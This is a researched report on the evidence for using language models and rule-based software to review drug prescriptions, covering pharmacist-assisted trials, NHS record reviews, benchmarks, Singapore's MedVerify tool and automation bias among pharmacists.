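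A language model relies on patterns from its training unless the software supplies a reference. In retrieval-augmented generation, the software searches a collection of documents for relevant passages and adds them to the prompt, but the search can return the wrong passage. *Locally Deployed Large Language Models for AI-Assisted Outpatient Prescription Review* (Liu, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that avoided this error by matching each drug's code to its official package insert and adding that text. If a code had no match, the software referred the drug to a pharmacist.

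The researchers counted a statement as false if it contradicted the insert or established guidance. With the inserts, the share of prescriptions for which the model stated something false fell from 19.7% to 4.7%, a large improvement from a simple method.

### Language models used with pharmacists

Ong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Large language model as clinical decision support system augments medication safety*, tested the arrangement hospitals are most likely to use, in which a pharmacist sees the model's findings before deciding. They wrote 40 complex hospital cases containing 91 errors, and an expert panel judged that about a third of the errors could cause serious harm. Six pharmacists in Singapore reviewed cases with and without Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in June 2024.

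Pharmacists found 61% of the problems when they used the model and 46% when they didn't, but the differences between pharmacists with the model, pharmacists alone and the model alone were not statistically significant (p = 0.38). Although the result is promising, the study had too few pharmacists and cases to establish that the model helped.

The model alone found 52% of the errors that could cause serious harm, and pharmacists using the model found 66%. In an earlier comparison of models, about 35% of the problems that Claude listed were correct. This is higher than the 16% for alerts at Erlangen, but the researchers had filled the test cases with errors, which makes a high percentage easier to reach.

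Adding reference documents helped weaker models but not Claude, which found 51% of the problems without them and 49% with them. The researchers suggest that the retrieved text sometimes conflicted with what Claude had learned in training, and that much of the task is clinical reasoning rather than looking up facts.

Liu and colleagues got a clearer result with real prescriptions. They used Qwen3-14B, a fairly small open model from April 2025 that runs on a hospital's own server. Two junior pharmacists in Shanghai reviewed 213 past outpatient prescriptions. For each prescription, one pharmacist worked unaided and the other used the model's findings.

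| | Pharmacist alone | Pharmacist with the model | Model alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty prescriptions found, of 62 | 34 (55%) | 61 (98%) | 62 (100%) |
| Sound prescriptions wrongly flagged, of 151 | 9 | 5 | 15 |
| Mean review time | 2.33 minutes | 1.12 minutes | Not measured |

The time for assisted review excludes the model's processing, which finished before the pharmacists began. In a live hold, that processing would count toward the patient's wait. Both pharmacists had only one or two years of practice, so a hospital couldn't assume the same gain for experienced staff.

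Of the model's 77 flags, 81% were correct, but 29% of all the prescriptions tested were faulty. If only 2% had been faulty, the same error rates would mean that about 17% of flags were correct.

More importantly for holds, the study doesn't show whether a language model would catch a drug interaction such as warfarin with trimethoprim-sulfamethoxazole, because none of the 213 prescriptions contained a clinically significant interaction. Of the 62 faulty prescriptions, 51 had an unsuitable indication, and the rest had problems with dose or duplication. The study therefore supports using a language model to check whether a drug fits the diagnosis.

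### Reviewing real NHS records

Normand and colleagues carried out the most detailed test on real patients' records. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model that OpenAI released in August 2025, to review records from general practices in Cheshire and Merseyside in England. An experienced clinician checked the model's review of each of 277 patients.

| Question | Result |
|---|---|
| Did the model flag patients who had a problem? | 206 of 206 (100% sensitivity) |
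| Did it leave patients without a problem unflagged? | 59 of 71 (83.1% specificity) |
| Did it list exactly the right problems, when there were any? | 121 of 206 (58.7%) |
| Was its whole review correct? | 130 of 277 (46.9%) |

The 46.9% includes the 59 patients for whom the correct answer was to do nothing. Among the 206 patients who had a problem, the model produced a fully correct review for 71, or about a third.

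A system that holds orders might only need to detect that something is wrong, since a pharmacist will decide what to do. The positive predictive value for detecting a problem was 94.5%, but the researchers had deliberately chosen many high-risk patients, and three-quarters of the sample had a problem. If one patient in ten had a problem, the same error rates would give a value of about 40%.

#### Why the model failed

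The researchers found 178 failures in 148 patients. Of these, 25 (14%) were factual errors, such as the model's claim that a brand of heart tablet contained an opioid. In the other 153, the model didn't properly apply its knowledge to the patient.

| Type of failure | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acting despite uncertainty | 51 | Stopping a specialist's drug without asking the specialist |
| Applying a guideline without regard to the patient | 49 | Restarting four heart drugs for a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped them |
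| Misunderstanding how care works in the UK | 30 | Treating two strengths of ramipril as a duplicate when together they made the intended dose |
| Facts wrong | 25 | Misstating what a tablet contains |
| Right goal, unsafe steps | 23 | Stopping amitriptyline at once instead of reducing it gradually |

In one of these failures, a patient was taking methotrexate, which suppresses the immune system, along with an anti-inflammatory painkiller. The model correctly identified the interaction between the drugs and recommended withholding methotrexate. The clinician thought this could bring back a serious disease and that the prescriber should ask a specialist first. If a hospital held the order on this advice, the hold could do more harm than the interaction.

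The prompt may have caused some of these mistakes. It required decisive, specific actions, and a referral to a specialist without further action did not count as an intervention. But it also included a note that duplicate prescriptions often make up an intended dose, and the model still flagged the ramipril. A better prompt would probably help with some failures but not all.

A reviewer judged 48.3% of the failures harmless and 43.5% likely to cause only mild harm if someone followed the advice. One failure could have caused severe harm, and none was likely to cause death. These patients were mostly taking long-term drugs at home, so mistakes with injections on a hospital ward could be more dangerous.

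The model's answers also changed when the researchers ran it again on the same record. It flagged the same patients again 96.4% of the time, but patients it hadn't flagged stayed unflagged only 62.9% of the time. If a hospital rescreened orders after every new blood result, holds could therefore appear for no medical reason.

The NHS test used coded records without free-text notes. Liu and colleagues also used just a few fields, such as age, diagnosis and dose. Neither study tested whether a model would find the sentence about the woman's warfarin in a nurse's note. Some of the NHS failures may have happened because the model never received notes containing the facts that would have prevented them.

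### Exam questions and simulated patients

Two larger tests used prepared questions, which are easier to score than real records but less like hospital work. For *RxSafeBench*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write 2,443 conversations between doctors and patients, each with a hidden drug risk. The tested model then chose one of three drugs: one unrelated to the illness, one that would treat it but was unsafe for the patient, and one that was suitable and safe.

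The best of the eight models, DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), chose correctly in 59.27% of cases involving a contraindication and 38.12% of those involving a drug interaction. GPT-4 scored 30.36% on interactions. Random guessing would score about 33%, so most of the models did worse than chance, possibly because they picked the drug that treats the illness without accounting for the interaction.

The low scores may also reflect problems with the test. The researchers treated a drug as safe if its entry in their database didn't list the risk in the conversation, so the "safe" answer could have had other drawbacks. GPT-4 scored the cases for quality without a pharmacist checking each one. Choosing a drug is also a different task from reviewing an order that already names both drugs.

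*Human-Level and Beyond* (Yang, Bian and colleagues, 2025) compared models with pharmacists on much the same test. The researchers built a question bank called RxBench from pharmacists' training textbooks and gave 100 of its questions to 27 pharmacists at three hospitals, who had two hours and no reference books.

| Type of question | Most senior pharmacists | A leading model |
|---|---|---|
| Single choice (51 questions) | 90.2% correct | Grok-4: 94.1% |
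| Multiple choice (10 questions) | 23.3% correct | Qwen3-235B-A22B: 80.0% |
| Short answer (39 questions) | Score of 0.322 | Gemini 2.5 Pro preview: 0.431 |

The gap on single-choice questions is only about two questions out of 51. The multiple-choice gap is large, but it comes from ten questions, and an answer counted as correct only if it included every right option and no wrong ones. The short-answer questions are closest to real review, because the pharmacist or model had to find the problem in a prescription and propose a correction. Even the best model scored below 0.5 out of 1.

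The pharmacists were not allowed reference books, a disadvantage they wouldn't face at work. The models may also have been trained on some of the textbook material. The comparison shows that leading models can recall a lot of pharmacy knowledge, which fits the NHS finding that most failures were not factual errors.

None of these five language-model studies tested a model released in 2026. Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, but their model was from April 2025. The newest model in the NHS comparison was from August 2025, and the RxBench results include Grok-4 from July 2025. Newer models may do better, but a hospital can't assume so from general progress. In the NHS study, giving gpt-oss-120b a higher reasoning setting slightly lowered its score, and a medically trained version of another model still scored far below gpt-oss-120b.

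### MedVerify in Singapore

Singapore's National University Health System (NUHS) is preparing to use AI to verify drug orders across its hospitals. One of its four new pharmacy tools, MedVerify, checks orders for unsuitable doses, contraindications and interactions. In an example from NUHS (2026), a doctor prescribed metoclopramide, for nausea, with the antipsychotic olanzapine. MedVerify flagged the order for a pharmacist because the two drugs together can cause movement disorders. According to Lianhe Zaobao's *医院用AI简化药务流程 药剂师可专注高值照护*, pharmacists treat all of the platform's results as advice and make the final decision.

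The published figures mix current workload, test results and hopes.

| Figure | What it is |
|---|---|
| Almost 6,600 orders reviewed a day | Current workload |
| About 310 hours a week spent on verification | Current workload |
| About 95% accuracy for MedVerify | Result of testing before roll-out |
| Up to 850 pharmacist hours saved a week | Goal for all four tools |
| Up to $2 million saved | Expectation at full deployment |
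| Gradual roll-out from the end of 2027 | Plan |

The goal of saving 850 hours equals all the time pharmacists now spend on the tasks the tools cover. NUHS could save that much only if the tools eliminated the work entirely, but pharmacists still make the final decision, so the actual saving will probably be much smaller.

The accuracy figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many orders in the test had a problem. If 2% did, software that approved every order would be 98% accurate. A hospital considering such a tool should ask how many problem orders it missed and how many sound orders it flagged.

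The tool that compares medicines on admission was 88% accurate in testing, so MedVerify could miss an interaction if a drug such as warfarin wasn't on the patient's list.

### Software that decides by itself

Rule-based software already releases and blocks some orders without a pharmacist's review at that stage, as it does at the Shanghai eye, ear, nose and throat hospital. Tang and colleagues explain that the hospital's rules came partly from past prescriptions. Such rules can repeat past mistakes, as a learned model can.

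Other hospitals check orders again later. Qin and colleagues describe a final review in Chengdu by the pharmacist who dispenses the drug, which includes orders that the software wrongly passed. This review makes such errors less dangerous, provided that the pharmacist has time to do it.

There is much less evidence for letting learned or language models decide alone, because in the studies above they either advised a person or ran on past records and test cases. Ong and colleagues suggest that hospitals with too few pharmacists could let a model screen orders first and pass only the flagged ones to a pharmacist. Ojha and colleagues propose that orders passing their rules could eventually go straight to dispensing. These ideas, like vendors' plans for autonomous verification, remain proposals until a hospital reports what happened to the orders that nobody reviewed.

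Showing that automatic release is safe takes a very large sample. Even if none of the 7,493 orders the Mayo software passed was dangerous, the true rate of dangerous orders among those it passes could be as high as about 1 in 2,500. At the pace of the study, the software would pass around 10,000 orders a week, so it could release about four dangerous orders a week without contradicting the results.

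### When reviewers trust the software too much

A human reviewer protects patients only if they can recognise when the software is wrong. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's suggestion without enough checking, makes this harder. It might lead a pharmacist to keep a mistaken hold in place and leave the patient without treatment, or to approve a dangerous order because the software didn't flag it.

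Ong and colleagues found a possible case of this. Pharmacists identified 52% of dosing errors on their own but only 43% with the model, although they did better with it on every other type of problem. The researchers note that Claude's training wasn't limited to current dosing guidelines. If the model approved a wrong dose, some pharmacists may have stopped looking. The study was too small to rule out chance.

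The overall results also suggest that the pharmacists didn't get the full benefit of a second opinion. The model alone found about half of the problems, pharmacists alone found 46%, and pharmacists using the model found 61%. If the model's misses had been unrelated to the pharmacists' and the pharmacists had accepted every correct finding, together they would have found nearly three-quarters. The pharmacists and the model may have tended to miss the same problems, or the pharmacists may have dismissed correct findings or searched less carefully because the model had already searched.

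Reading a model's output can sway experts too. In the NHS study, the clinician read the model's review before judging each patient. That review agreed with the clinician about whether the patient had a problem 95.7% of the time. Normand and colleagues estimated from repeated runs that a fresh review by the same model would agree 87.8% of the time. The two figures should have been close if the clinician had judged independently. This rough calculation suggests that the model's reported sensitivity and specificity are too high.

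The pharmacists in Shanghai were better at rejecting false alarms. The model wrongly flagged 15 sound prescriptions, while the pharmacists who saw its findings wrongly flagged only five, so they must have dismissed at least ten of the model's mistakes. The model caught every faulty prescription, including one that the pharmacists missed, so the study couldn't test whether they would have noticed a faulty prescription that the model let through. Their review time halved, which could mean that the evidence was easier to find or that they barely looked at unflagged prescriptions.

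A randomised trial, *Effect of Artificial Intelligence Helpfulness and Uncertainty on Cognitive Interactions with Pharmacists*, used a design that could help separate these explanations. Each pharmacist checked 200 filled drugs against reference images, half of them with AI help, while a device tracked their eye movements. One form of help showed only whether the AI classified the drug's imprint, colour, shape and score line as matching. The other also showed the AI's uncertainty. The trial tested pill recognition rather than judgements about interactions, but researchers could use the same method to see whether a pharmacist still looks at the INR after the software has passed an order.

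Hospitals could run a similar test before they let the software hold orders. Pharmacists would review a set of past orders that includes some deliberately wrong holds and some dangerous orders that the software appears to have passed. Their decisions would then be compared with those of colleagues who review the same orders without seeing the AI's verdicts. The set should include enough sound orders to resemble a normal shift, because people who expect errors in half the cases will check more carefully than they would at work.
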